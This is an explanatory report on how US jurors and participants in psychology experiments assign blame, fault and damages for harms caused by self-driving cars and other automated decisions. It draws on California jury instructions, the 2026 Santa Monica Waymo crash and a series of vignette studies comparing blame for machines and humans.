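# How lay jurors assign blame for harms caused by automated decisions

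## What does a jury decide when an automated decision has hurt someone?

When someone in the United States is injured and sues for money, a jury of ordinary citizens may decide who was at fault and how much they owe. Jurors have long done this for careless drivers, surgeons and factory owners. Some injuries now result from automated decisions, which are choices that a machine makes or recommends, such as a car's steering, a diagnostic program's alert, or an action by an AI agent (software that carries out tasks on its own). Psychologists and legal scholars study how lay people judge such harms, mainly by giving volunteers invented cases and comparing their answers with judgments of the same harm caused by a person. Most of the evidence comes from the United States because civil juries, which decide lawsuits over money rather than criminal charges, are chiefly an American institution.

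On the morning of January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph with nobody inside. The speed limit there was 25 mph, though a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet to the south. The Waymo braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped. She reported minor injuries.

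Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that hard braking cut the car's speed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. Waymo's own model estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around (*ODI Resume*, 2026). That investigation includes the seconds before the girl appeared, when a cautious driver might already have slowed down, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

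### The questions a jury answers

Suppose the girl's family sued Waymo for negligence and the case reached a California jury. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), one of the model instructions that judges in the state read to jurors, requires the plaintiff (the person suing) to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. A defendant can be negligent only if it had a legal duty to take care. The judge, rather than the jury, decides whether that duty exists because it is a question of law, and California starts from the position that everyone owes others ordinary care.

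The jury decides whether the defendant failed to take the care a sensible person would have taken in the same circumstances. Falling short of this standard, called reasonable care, is a breach. As Peters explains in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (1999), jurors must put themselves in the defendant's position at the time and judge the conduct by whether it was reasonable, not by how things turned out.

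It is not obvious what standard a self-driving car should be judged by. Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, illustrate this with a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across an unlit road in Tempe, Arizona. A human driver would probably not have seen her in time either. But the car had lidar, a laser sensor that works in the dark, and it reportedly detected her six seconds before impact, which was long enough to stop. Uber had disabled the automatic braking. The car did no worse than would be expected of a human driver, but it fell far short of what its own equipment allowed. Marchant and Bazzi do not settle which comparison the law should use, but they predict that plaintiffs will choose the second, since in almost any crash a lawyer can argue that such a capable machine should have detected the danger.

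The jury next decides factual cause. The council's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. Conduct is normally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. So if the jurors in Santa Monica decided that a careful driver would have passed the queue at 10 mph, they would still have to find that the girl would have avoided the injuries she suffered at that speed. The plaintiff has to show that this is more likely than not. Waymo could not avoid responsibility merely by pointing to the Suburban that hid her from view, because under *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor stays responsible even if another person or event was one too.

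Jurors may consider foreseeability, or how far someone could have seen the harm coming, when they decide on breach. For example, they may ask how likely it was, at 8:30 on a school morning, that a child would run out between stopped cars. They may consider it again when they decide whether the carelessness was a legal cause of this injury and not just one of many events that led to it. Judges also weigh foreseeability when they rule on duty, but only for a general category of conduct, and they leave the particular crash to the jury.

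Last, the jurors put a figure on the harm. On the council's model verdict form, *CACI No. VF-401. Negligence* (2025), they enter past and future economic loss, such as medical bills and lost earnings, and then past and future noneconomic loss, such as pain. These are compensatory damages, and their purpose is to make up for what the plaintiff lost. If the plaintiff was also negligent, the jurors divide responsibility between the two sides in percentages that add up to 100, and the judge reduces the award to match. With total damages of $100,000 and 20 percent of the responsibility on an injured pedestrian, the pedestrian would receive $80,000. (Rules for dividing fault among several parties differ from state to state.)

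Punitive damages are a separate sum meant to punish the defendant and deter others. The New Mexico Supreme Court's model verdict form, *UJI 13-302F NMRA* (2025), requires jurors to leave them out of the plaintiff's total loss. Punitive damages also require much worse conduct than a lapse of care. A sample claim for them on NMOneSource, the state's online collection of legal materials, alleges "utter indifference to, or conscious disregard for, the safety of others". A company would not fit that description just because its software misjudged a gap between cars, but it might if it knew of the fault and kept its cars on the road. Marchant and Bazzi expect punitive awards against makers of self-driving cars to be larger and more frequent than in earlier car cases, partly because they think jurors will be hard on an exotic technology that its makers promoted as safe. They based this 2020 forecast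 on jury psychology and older car litigation, not on a count of verdicts.

### Careless conduct and defective products

A negligence claim is about what someone did. If a person had been driving in Santa Monica, the jurors would have examined that person's speed and attention. With no driver, they would have to examine the conduct of the people who designed, tested and deployed the system. California law allows for this, since under *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025) a plaintiff can accuse a manufacturer of carelessness in designing or making a product.

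Under strict liability, the plaintiff can also sue over a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1200. Strict Liability* (2023) covers three kinds of defect. A car that leaves the factory with a misaligned sensor has a manufacturing defect, even if the maker took all possible care. Software that is set to pass a school queue too fast would have a design defect. The third kind is a missing or inadequate warning. California courts have extended this protection to bystanders because, unlike buyers, they cannot inspect the product or choose a reputable brand. The plaintiff still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

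Lawsuits over automated driving are likely to focus on design, because the same system runs in every car of a fleet (NHTSA estimated that about 3,067 Waymos had the system involved in the Santa Monica incident). In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court set out two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff may use either or both. Under the first, a design is defective if the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

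The choice of test matters a good deal for a lay jury. Under the council's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), jurors applying the consumer test rely on their own sense of what people expect. Expert witnesses generally may not testify on that point, and the manufacturer may not defend itself with an expert analysis of risks and benefits. A design can fail this test even if its benefits outweigh its risks. The judge must first rule on whether ordinary people can form minimum safety expectations about the product in the circumstances of the accident, such as a driverless car passing a school at drop-off time. If the judge thinks they can't, the jurors must weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and experts may testify about both.

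The two kinds of claim can be nearly the same in design cases, and a California appeals court held in 1998 that no practical difference remained between them. Strict liability ordinarily does not apply to businesses that mainly provide a service. Waymo sells rides rather than cars, so its lawyers could argue that the product rules do not apply to it. Similarly, a California hospital is not strictly liable for a defective product it provides during treatment, so a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic program would normally have to sue the hospital for negligence.

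### Cause, blame, fault and payment

In everyday speech, "responsible" can refer to four different judgments, which studies of automated harm often fail to distinguish. The first is about physical cause. The Waymo caused the girl's injury by hitting her, and her dash into the road was also a cause. The second is blame, the moral judgment that someone deserves criticism for the harm. Most people would not blame a driver who had done everything right and still hit a child. The third is legal fault, a finding under a judge's instructions that a party failed in a duty and so caused the harm. The fourth is about who should pay.

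Moral blame, legal fault and liability to pay can occur in almost any combination. A driver who was reading messages deserves blame, but is not legally at fault for an injury that even the most attentive driver would have caused. A manufacturer may owe money for a defect that no care would have prevented. California's verdict form has lines for negligence, cause, damages and percentages of responsibility, but none for moral blame, so a juror who thinks the company behaved disgracefully cannot record that on the form.

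Payment is an especially poor guide to the other three, because so many cases settle. Marchant and Bazzi describe a collision in San Francisco in December 2017 between a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, and a General Motors car in self-driving mode. The police report put the fault on Nilsson alone. He sued, General Motors settled for an undisclosed sum, and his lawyer said he was satisfied. Uber also settled quickly with Herzberg's relatives. Tesla settled a suit over the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2023, as Chen reported in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). No jury decided whether the company was at fault in any of these cases.

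### How researchers measure these judgments

Because there are few verdicts to study, researchers run experiments. They usually use matched vignettes, which are short descriptions of a case in two versions that differ only in whether a human or a machine acted. Each participant is randomly assigned one version. In a large enough sample, the two groups will be much alike in age, politics and feelings about technology, so any sizeable gap between their answers should come from the difference in wording.

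This experimental design predates the interest in AI. Peters describes an experiment by Susan and Gary LaBine, who had people read about therapists treating potentially violent patients. Some readers learned that the patient went on to commit violence, some that no harm followed, and some learned nothing about the outcome. Those who learned of the violence rated it as more foreseeable than the others did. Replacing a human with a machine is a less controlled change than replacing an ending, because a reader who sees "automated system" may also picture better sensors or a rich company, even if the vignette mentions neither.

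Some researchers ask participants to rate blame, for instance from 0 for none to 10 for the most possible, and others ask them to divide 100 percent of the responsibility among the parties. Mock verdicts come closest to a trial. Participants, usually people eligible for jury service, receive legal instructions and find for one side or the other. In mock trials that Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens ran, defendants won more often when jurors decided liability before hearing any testimony about damages, but the plaintiffs who did win received more. As Peters points out, real trials have higher stakes, fuller facts and group deliberation, and how well mock results carry over to them is a separate question. For example, ten jurors must agree on each answer on New Mexico's form, while a participant alone at a screen answers without having to persuade anyone else.

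The wording of the question matters as much as the format. In a hypothetical experiment, 200 people read about a delivery van that hits a pedestrian. Half read that a driver called Dana was at the wheel, and the other half read that an automated system was driving.

| Question | Dana drives | The system drives |
|---|---|---|
| How far did Dana / the system cause the injury? (0–10) | 7 | 7 |
| How much blame does Dana / the system deserve? (0–10) | 6 | 3 |
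| How much blame does Dana / the company that built the system deserve? (0–10) | 6 | 7 |
| Did the defendant fail to use reasonable care? (share answering yes) | 45% | 45% |
| Should the defendant pay the medical bills? (share answering yes) | 55% | 80% |

The same readers, with the same opinions, can seem lenient or harsh toward machines depending on which question they are asked. A researcher who asked only the second question would conclude that they judge machines less harshly than people. One who asked only the third would conclude that they judge machines slightly more harshly, and one who asked only the fourth would find no difference.

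Percentages can also mislead because they have to add up to 100. Suppose Dana's readers put 60 percent of the blame on Dana and 40 percent on the pedestrian. The other group has three parties to blame, and puts 30 percent on the system, 40 percent on the company and 30 percent on the pedestrian. The system and the company together get 70 percent, more than Dana did, and the pedestrian's share is 10 points lower even though she stepped into the road in exactly the same way. Comparing only the system's share with Dana's would make the second group look lenient toward machines.

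## Is the same harm judged more harshly when a machine caused it?

César Hidalgo and his team ran dozens of experiments in which thousands of Americans judged the same action by a person or by a machine. Participants forgave machines less readily than they forgave people for accidents, especially accidents that physically hurt someone. The scenarios included an excavator accidentally digging up a grave and a coastal town getting no warning of a tsunami. Hidalgo wrote about the results in the book *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021) and in a Scientific American article, *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*.

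The team then built a statistical model that predicted how wrong each action seemed from participants' ratings of how harmful and how intentional it was. Wrongness rose with the product of the two ratings for human actors, but almost entirely with harm for machines. Suppose two actions both score 8 out of 10 for harm, but one scores 1 for intention and the other 9. The products are 8 and 72, so a person would be judged far more harshly for the second action, while a machine would be judged about the same for both.

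If that is right, people would judge a machine more harshly than a person after a pure accident but less harshly when the harm looks deliberate, so they are not simply biased against machines. But the model depends on ratings of intention, and someone who is already angry about an action may rate it as more intentional. Participants may also have seen little intention in any machine, in which case the model was based on very few cases of machine harm that seemed deliberate.

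### Crashes

Most matched comparisons of accidents involve cars. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies in which participants read short stories about a driver who made a mistake and crashed. The driver was a human for some participants and a machine for others. The first study had 198 participants, who read six stories each, and the second had 317, who read five. Participants rated the driver's blame for each crash on a 100-point scale.

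The researchers also varied how hard the situation was. Most people would get through the simple situations without a mistake. The complex ones added further complications, and the novel ones required something drivers rarely do, such as illegally crossing the central line to get around a stationary vehicle. Across both kinds of driver, average blame in the second study fell from 73 in simple situations to 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants blamed the machine more than the human in both novel and complex situations, and the result for simple situations was inconclusive. This pattern doesn't reflect the fact that computers are good at fast calculation and bad at improvising, which might have led people to excuse a self-driving car in novel situations and blame it heavily in complex ones.

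The gap was small. The published test statistics imply that only 2 or 3 percent of the variation in blame went with the kind of driver. (The article gives two slightly different sets of statistics for the same comparisons, but the gap is statistically significant in both.)

*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) found an exception for near misses. In the study, 206 people in the UK imagined riding in a car that runs into trouble. In one scenario, a child runs out from between two parked cars and the car swerves. It then misses everything, hits a parked car, or hits a parked car and injures the passenger. Each participant read six scenarios with all three kinds of ending. Half read that the driver was an experienced person with an impeccable safety record, and half that it was an advanced computer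 system with an equally good record. In five of the six scenarios, participants blamed the computer more than the human driver (η² = 0.04, meaning about 4 percent of the variation in ratings was associated with the kind of driver), but only when the car hit something.

In the sixth scenario, a car passing a stopped bus met pedestrians crossing in front of the bus, and participants blamed a human driver more than an automated car (η² = 0.03). Zhang and colleagues suspected that this was because passengers who have just got off a bus often cross the road, so an alert human should treat a stopped bus as a warning. In the other scenarios the danger appeared suddenly, and people may expect a computer to react faster than a person.

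To check this, the researchers gave 200 new participants four scenarios, each with a strong-warning version and a weak-warning version. In one scenario, a pedestrian at the curb faced either toward the road or away from it before stepping out, and the stopped vehicle was either a bus or a truck. Participants blamed the computer more when the warning was weak and the human more when it was strong. But the shift was small (η² = 0.02), and one at least that large would occur about 3 times in 100 if the strength of the warning made no difference, so the evidence for this explanation of the reversal is fairly thin.

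If the explanation holds, the way a lawyer describes a crash could greatly affect how jurors assign blame. The girl in Santa Monica came out suddenly from behind another vehicle, and participants blamed the computer more for that kind of danger. But if a lawyer stressed the school drop-off, the same crash would resemble the bus scenario, and people might then blame a human driver more than a Waymo for failing to slow down.

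The same Cardiff group later studied how people blame drivers who break traffic rules. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in the UK, each with nine scenarios and blame ratings from 0 to 10. The driver was either a professional or a fully autonomous system, again with matching safety records. Some scenarios were emergencies, such as a deer or a pedestrian in the road, while others were less urgent, such as a slow cyclist or a tow truck blocking the lane. The driver then crossed the center line, and the story ended in either a collision with minor injuries or a near miss.

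In the first experiment (129 people), the lane line was broken, so crossing it was legal. Participants blamed the autonomous system more than the human in emergencies, but not in calmer situations. In the second (152 people), the driver illegally crossed solid double lines. Participants blamed the autonomous system more in both kinds of situation, with an average of 4.54 against 3.86 for the human (η² = 0.03). In the third (171 people), the driver obeyed the law and stayed in the lane, which sometimes led to a collision or a traffic jam. Participants again blamed the autonomous system more (η² = 0.04), although the researchers had predicted that people would blame a machine less than a human for following the rules.

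Participants blamed the self-driving car more than the human both for breaking the law and for obeying it. This pattern is hard to explain as a view about what the car should have done. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the consequences dominated people's judgments, much as Hidalgo's model would predict. In the second experiment, average blame was 5.49 after a collision and 2.90 after a near miss. That difference accounted for 34 percent of the variation in ratings, while whether the driver was a human or a machine accounted for 3 percent. Contrary to an earlier finding, the extra blame for the machine in these experiments was not confined to collisions.

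### When people know more about the crash

Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, ran a much larger experiment, with 2,647 participants from several countries. Each participant played an investigator looking into a collision between another car and either a human-driven taxi or a self-driving car at a busy intersection. Only the other car's driver was hurt. The researchers deliberately left the cause unclear in the first description. After reading it, participants rated blame at 64.0 out of 100 for the self-driving car and 59.8 for the taxi driver. The gap is small, at 0.16 standard deviations (d = 0.16; by convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large).

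Participants then learned five more facts, each varied at random, such as whether the driver could have foreseen the crash and whether the driver had tried to prevent it. Average blame rose to 72.9, and the difference between human and machine disappeared. From the same initial rating, participants raised the taxi driver's blame by about 2.6 points more than the car's.

The difference was much larger when participants rated other parties. They gave the taxi company a blame rating of 68.4 when the car drove itself and 34.8 when a human drove (d = 1.05). They gave the self-driving car's programmer 70.9 and its manufacturer 65.7, but gave the human driver's instructor 21.1. The injured driver also received slightly more blame after a crash with a self-driving car (26.3 against 20.9). Participants rated each party separately, so the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

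Participants gave the human driver and the automated car similar final ratings, but the company's score matters more for a trial because nobody can sue a car. A taxi company that replaced its drivers with software would attract about twice as much blame for the same collision as it would with human drivers. Its score of 68.4 is still slightly below the average of 72.9 that participants gave the drivers themselves. The company therefore seems to be treated harshly compared with a human driver's employer, but not compared with the human driver.

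Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, also found no difference between humans and machines. Across three studies with 628 people in total, participants read cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently and contributed to a harm. When one of them had broken a norm and the other had not, participants blamed the one that broke it more, and by a similar margin whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other, again regardless of which was which. (Cases in which a person is supposed to supervise the machine produce different results, which a later section covers.)

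Both experiments suggest that who or what was driving matters less once people know exactly what went wrong. Someone who reads only that a self-driving car crashed may assume that the car had a fault. Such assumptions could explain part of the extra blame machines receive, which would be reassuring for trials, where jurors hear days of evidence. They can't explain all of it, because participants in Franklin and colleagues' studies knew that the driver had made a mistake and still blamed the machine more.

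Sample size also helps to explain why the results differ. Converted to the same scale, the gaps in the smaller driving studies were around d = 0.25 to 0.4, compared with 0.16 in the largest one. Part of the difference arises because the smaller studies averaged each person's ratings over several crashes, which removes noise and makes the same gap look bigger in standard deviations. But small studies also tend to reach statistical significance only when they overestimate an effect. With 100 people in each group and one rating per person, an experiment would detect a true gap of 0.16 only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 600 people per group. A null result from a few hundred people does not rule out a small bias against machines, but it makes a large one unlikely.

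### Discrimination and other moral wrongs

People judge discrimination more leniently when a machine causes it. Bigman and colleagues (2023) found that people felt less moral outrage at gender discrimination in hiring when an algorithm made the decisions than when a human did. They attributed the difference to participants being less inclined to believe that the algorithm was motivated by prejudice.

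Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making*, adapted Bigman's materials for China. Each of their 176 participants read about three companies. One screened out job applicants who had good experience but no degree from a prestigious university. Another laid off staff, more than 80 percent of them over 35. The third approved only one woman for four management posts, although far more women than men had applied. Depending on the participant's group, either an AI algorithm or a human manager made the decisions.

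Participants answered 15 questions on a seven-point scale about how they judged the decision, how they felt about it and what they were prepared to do about it. They reacted less strongly to the AI on all three.

| Reaction (1–7) | Human manager | AI | Share of variation (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgment | 5.18 | 4.68 | 0.06 |
| Moral emotion | 5.32 | 4.24 | 0.16 |
| Willingness to act | 5.15 | 4.00 | 0.15 |

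The gaps in emotion and willingness to act (d = 0.7 to 0.8) are roughly two to three times as large as those in the smaller driving studies. The gap in moral judgment, the closest of the three to a juror's task, is only about d = 0.5. People seem to recognize discrimination by an algorithm as wrong without getting very angry about it. The reported scores don't include how much people blamed the company, so it is unclear whether employers would face the same extra blame as the taxi company did.

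People also judge machines more leniently than humans for wrongs other than discrimination. In *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022) took moral wrongs by AI systems that people had encountered and reported in earlier research, and wrote nearly identical versions with a human wrongdoer. Participants judged the humans' behavior to be more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy.

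The result was the same in a second study, where showing participants both versions made no significant difference. This matters because a defense lawyer might ask jurors to imagine a person doing what the machine did, hoping to make their judgments consistent. In their written explanations, participants often described the AI as programmed and therefore not acting on purpose. They tended to see the humans either as fully responsible or as having made an honest mistake.

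Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, tested a wider range of wrongs, using 18 scenarios that covered harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion of authority, degradation and oppression. In one, a weight-loss kiosk told a woman she looked fat in her jeans. In another, a dog-training robot jabbed a dog to make it do tricks. Participants blamed the machines less than the humans for every type of wrong, and more often said that a machine's action was not wrong at all.

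Some of these pairs were not closely matched, though. In one scenario, the human referee was "intentionally making bad calls" to help a favored team, while the robot referee was just making bad calls. Readers who blamed the human more may have been responding to the word "intentionally". Such mismatches are hard to avoid, because many wrongs are partly defined by what the wrongdoer meant to do, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for a robot to favor a team.

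### Accidents and motives

Published reviews summarize this research in opposite ways. Hu and colleagues write that AI's unethical decisions provoke weaker moral reactions than humans' do, across many kinds of situations. According to another review, *How AI Reshapes Human Morality*, people tend to blame AI more than humans for harm. These summaries can be reconciled if people judge machines more harshly than humans for accidents, but less harshly for wrongs that depend on motive, such as prejudice or betrayal. The table shows how well the main comparisons fit this pattern.

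| Study | Harm or wrong | Judged more harshly | Fits the pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American (Hidalgo) | Accidents, especially with physical harm | Machine | Yes |
| Franklin and colleagues | Driving mistakes that end in a crash | Machine, slightly | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | Sudden road hazards | Machine | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | Road hazards with a clear warning | Human | No |
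| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | Crossing or not crossing a center line | Machine, except in calm, legal cases | Mostly |
| Stojilović and colleagues | Collision at an intersection | Machine at first, then neither | Partly |
| Meier and colleagues | Broken norms in driving, medicine and the military | Neither | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Discrimination at work | Human | Yes |
| Wilson and colleagues | Moral wrongs from real life | Human | Mostly |
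| Maninger and Shank | 18 moral violations | Human | Mostly |

The pattern is a reasonable first guess, but these studies cannot establish it because they differ in too many other ways. Most of the accident studies involve a car crash in which someone may be physically hurt, while in most of the others someone loses a job or is insulted. Participants may therefore be responding to the type of harm, or to their ideas about self-driving cars, rather than to motive. The studies also measure different reactions, such as blame for a crash and outrage at an employer.

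A better test would keep the harm the same and change only the motive. Stojilović and colleagues did something close to this. One of the five facts they varied was whether the driver caused the collision on purpose. Blame for a deliberate collision was 11.9 points higher for the taxi driver and 5.8 points higher for the self-driving car. The effect was about twice as large for the human, as the pattern predicts. But intention still made some difference for the car, so Hidalgo goes too far in treating a machine's intentions as irrelevant.

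Across the 64 combinations of driver and facts in that experiment, average blame ranged from 42.8 to 91.5 for the human and from 51.6 to 84.2 for the car. Blame was highest for a human who wanted the crash, caused it deliberately and made no effort to stop it. It was lowest for a human who did not intend the crash, could not have foreseen it and tried to prevent it. Each combination had only a few dozen participants, so the exact figures are uncertain, but evidence about the driver's state of mind seems to be able to help or hurt a human more than it can a machine.

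Several results don't fit this pattern. The most direct conflict comes from an older driving experiment by Li and colleagues (2016), cited by Stojilović and colleagues, in which people blamed self-driving cars less than human drivers for injuring pedestrians. Hu and colleagues describe others. In one, people were less dissatisfied with a robot pharmacist's prescription errors than with a human pharmacist's. In another, they were less outraged when an AI system lost their luggage than when a person did. None of these mistakes was malicious, so under the simple version of the pattern people should have judged the machine more harshly. Limiting the pattern to accidents that physically injure someone would exclude the luggage result, but not Li's.

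The pattern also does not hold for some deliberate choices. Hedrih (2023) reported in *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* that Chinese students blamed an AI more than a human for its decision in a trolley dilemma (whether to sacrifice one person to save five), but not in a variant that involved pushing someone off a bridge. Participants in a Vanderbilt University study, *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, blamed AI advisers more than human ones, so the harsher treatment of machines is not limited to crashes.

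The evidence on accidents is more relevant to civil juries, because a plaintiff can prove negligence without showing a bad motive. The driving studies suggest that jurors will at first judge a self-driving car slightly more harshly than a human driver, though the difference may shrink or disappear as they learn the details. The company behind the car faces a greater disadvantage. Motive matters if the plaintiff seeks punitive damages, but jurors would then be judging the company's human managers rather than the machine.

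## Why do the judgments differ, and is algorithm aversion the reason?

Distrust of algorithms, the simplest explanation for harsh judgments of machines, doesn't explain the whole pattern. General distrust should make people harsher on machines whatever the machines do, but participants in the experiments were mostly harsher about accidents and more lenient about discrimination and other wrongs that depend on motive. To explain both results, it helps to start with how people assign blame in general.

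### How people get from a harm to blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe a series of questions that they call the Path Model. Someone who notices that an event has violated a norm first asks whether an agent, meaning a person or a group, caused it. If no agent did, they may feel angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame. If an agent did, they ask whether the agent acted intentionally. For an intentional act, they consider the agent's reasons, and assign little blame if the reasons were good and a great deal if they were bad. For an unintentional act, they ask whether the agent should have prevented the harm (obligation) and could have done so (capacity).

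People may run through these questions quickly and without noticing. But according to Malle and colleagues, they can usually give grounds for their blame afterwards, because other people expect it. Someone can call an act "just wrong" without giving a reason, but it would be odd to insist that a driver deserves blame and refuse to say why. Anger needs no such grounds, and people can be angry at the weather. This is one reason to be careful with experiments that measure outrage at a machine, since outrage and blame don't always occur together.

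In the hypothetical delivery van case, Dana is driving at dusk when a pedestrian steps out from between two parked cars, one second before the van reaches her. Dana caused the injury, did not intend it and had an obligation to watch the road. The remaining factor is her capacity to prevent the injury. If a driver needs about a second and a half to notice a pedestrian and start braking, Dana could not have prevented the collision at the speed she was driving, and most people would blame her very little.

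Suppose the automated system is driving. Some people will not accept that software is an agent, so they will look for an agent behind it, usually the company. Others will accept that it is one and continue to the next steps on the path. The system didn't intend the harm, and it had an obligation to drive safely. But it can see in the dark and start braking within a fraction of a second, so the one-second warning that excuses Dana counts against the system, because it might have had time to stop.

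Jurors can also place the company on the intentional branch. Its engineers chose months earlier how fast the van should pass a line of parked cars, though they did not want to hurt anyone. A juror who regards that choice as the real violation will ask about the company's reasons, and delivering more parcels per hour is not a good one. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, quote the philosopher Patrick Lin, who argues similarly that people may forgive a driver for a bad split-second decision, but programmers have time to get it right.

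The Path Model also fits Bigman and colleagues' explanation for why people react more mildly when an algorithm discriminates. In the model, people assign the most blame for intentional acts done for bad reasons. Prejudice is such a reason, and people are less inclined to attribute it to an algorithm.

Psychologists disagree about whether people take the steps in this order. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman argues that the process can run in both directions because it depends on imagining how things could have gone differently. Three experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* support this. Participants judged that people with relevant knowledge had done more to cause an outcome than people who acted the same way without it. Knowledge made it easier to imagine how those people could have prevented the outcome. On a strict reading of the Path Model, participants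 should have judged cause before considering what anyone knew.

The experiments were about human actors. If people judge machines the same way, better sensors could be a disadvantage in court. The Uber car that hit Elaine Herzberg reportedly detected her beforehand. Jurors might see it as more blameworthy, and as more of a cause of her death, than a car that never detected her.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

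If blame requires an agent, people should blame a machine more when it seems to have a mind. Psychologists who study mind perception, or how people attribute minds to others, usually distinguish agency (the capacity to plan, choose and control oneself) from experience (the capacity to feel things such as pain or pleasure). People tend to credit robots with some agency and almost no experience.

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, tested how much calling a machine a robot changes the blame it receives. In one scenario, a worker at a car plant was repairing a conveyor belt when a metal rod pierced his shoulder. Either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" was moving the rod, and the story was otherwise identical. Across 24 such scenarios, participants gave the robots about 0.3 points more agency than the machines on a seven-point scale, and 0.3 to 0.35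 points more blame. They rated both as having almost no capacity for experience. Differences in perceived agency accounted statistically for about half of the extra blame. This result is correlational, and Dawtry and Callan did not test whether blaming a robot leads people to see more agency in it.

In another experiment, 282 people read about a humanoid military robot that fired its machine gun during a raid in which a civilian girl was fatally wounded. Participants blamed a sophisticated version of the robot more than a basic one, but the sophisticated version also had better sensors and was better at recognizing people. Participants may therefore have blamed it more because it was better able to avoid shooting the girl (the capacity step of the Path Model) than because it seemed to have more of a mind.

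Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, made an AI seem more human without improving its abilities. Participants read about an AI that, for example, put high-status staff ahead of others for COVID-19 vaccines. Some were told that the AI was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog, and they found it more at fault than other participants found the same AI without the description. In Joo's last experiment, an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old, and participants divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the AI and several human parties. The human-like version in this experiment, Tony, played the guitar but was also described as having "situational awareness" and being able to make intentional decisions.

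| Experiment and party judged | Less human-like or sophisticated | More human-like or sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Dawtry and Callan: robot (1–7) | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Dawtry and Callan: commanding officer (1–7) | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Joo, vaccine and news cases: AI (1–7) | 2.36 | 3.03 |
| Joo, vaccine and news cases: company (1–7) | 5.63 | 6.04 |
| Joo, video case: AI (share of 100%) | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Joo, video case: company (share of 100%) | 29.5% | 23.2% |

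Human-like descriptions consistently raised blame for the machine, but from a low level, and even Tony got only a tenth of the responsibility. The company's share fell only where the shares had to add up to 100. When participants rated each party separately, the company's score rose slightly, though not significantly. The evidence from the video case is also weak. Joo used a one-tailed test, which counts a difference only in the predicted direction. Neither the increase in the AI's blame nor the decrease in the company's would have been significant under the usual two-tailed test.

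Other research has found similar results for the machine itself. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes one experiment in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for failing at a task, and another in which a robot that behaved autonomously got more blame and more credit. Findings about the humans involved are less consistent. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, found that a more sophisticated AI drew blame away from its human user, whereas the officer in Dawtry and Callan's study got the same blame either way.

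Mind perception can explain why people often blame machines less than humans for betrayal or prejudice, but not why they blame machines more for crashes. People see more mind in a human driver than in a car, so if perceived mind alone determined blame, they would blame the human more.

### What algorithm aversion can explain

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, participants either predicted how well MBA students had done, using application data, or estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions more accurately. Participants first saw how the model performed, how a human performed, both or neither, and then chose whether to tie their pay to the model's future predictions or to a human's.

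Participants who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. According to Rachlinski and Wistrich, people lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a human after comparable errors.

Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts, and could revise it after getting advice. They moved further toward the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake.

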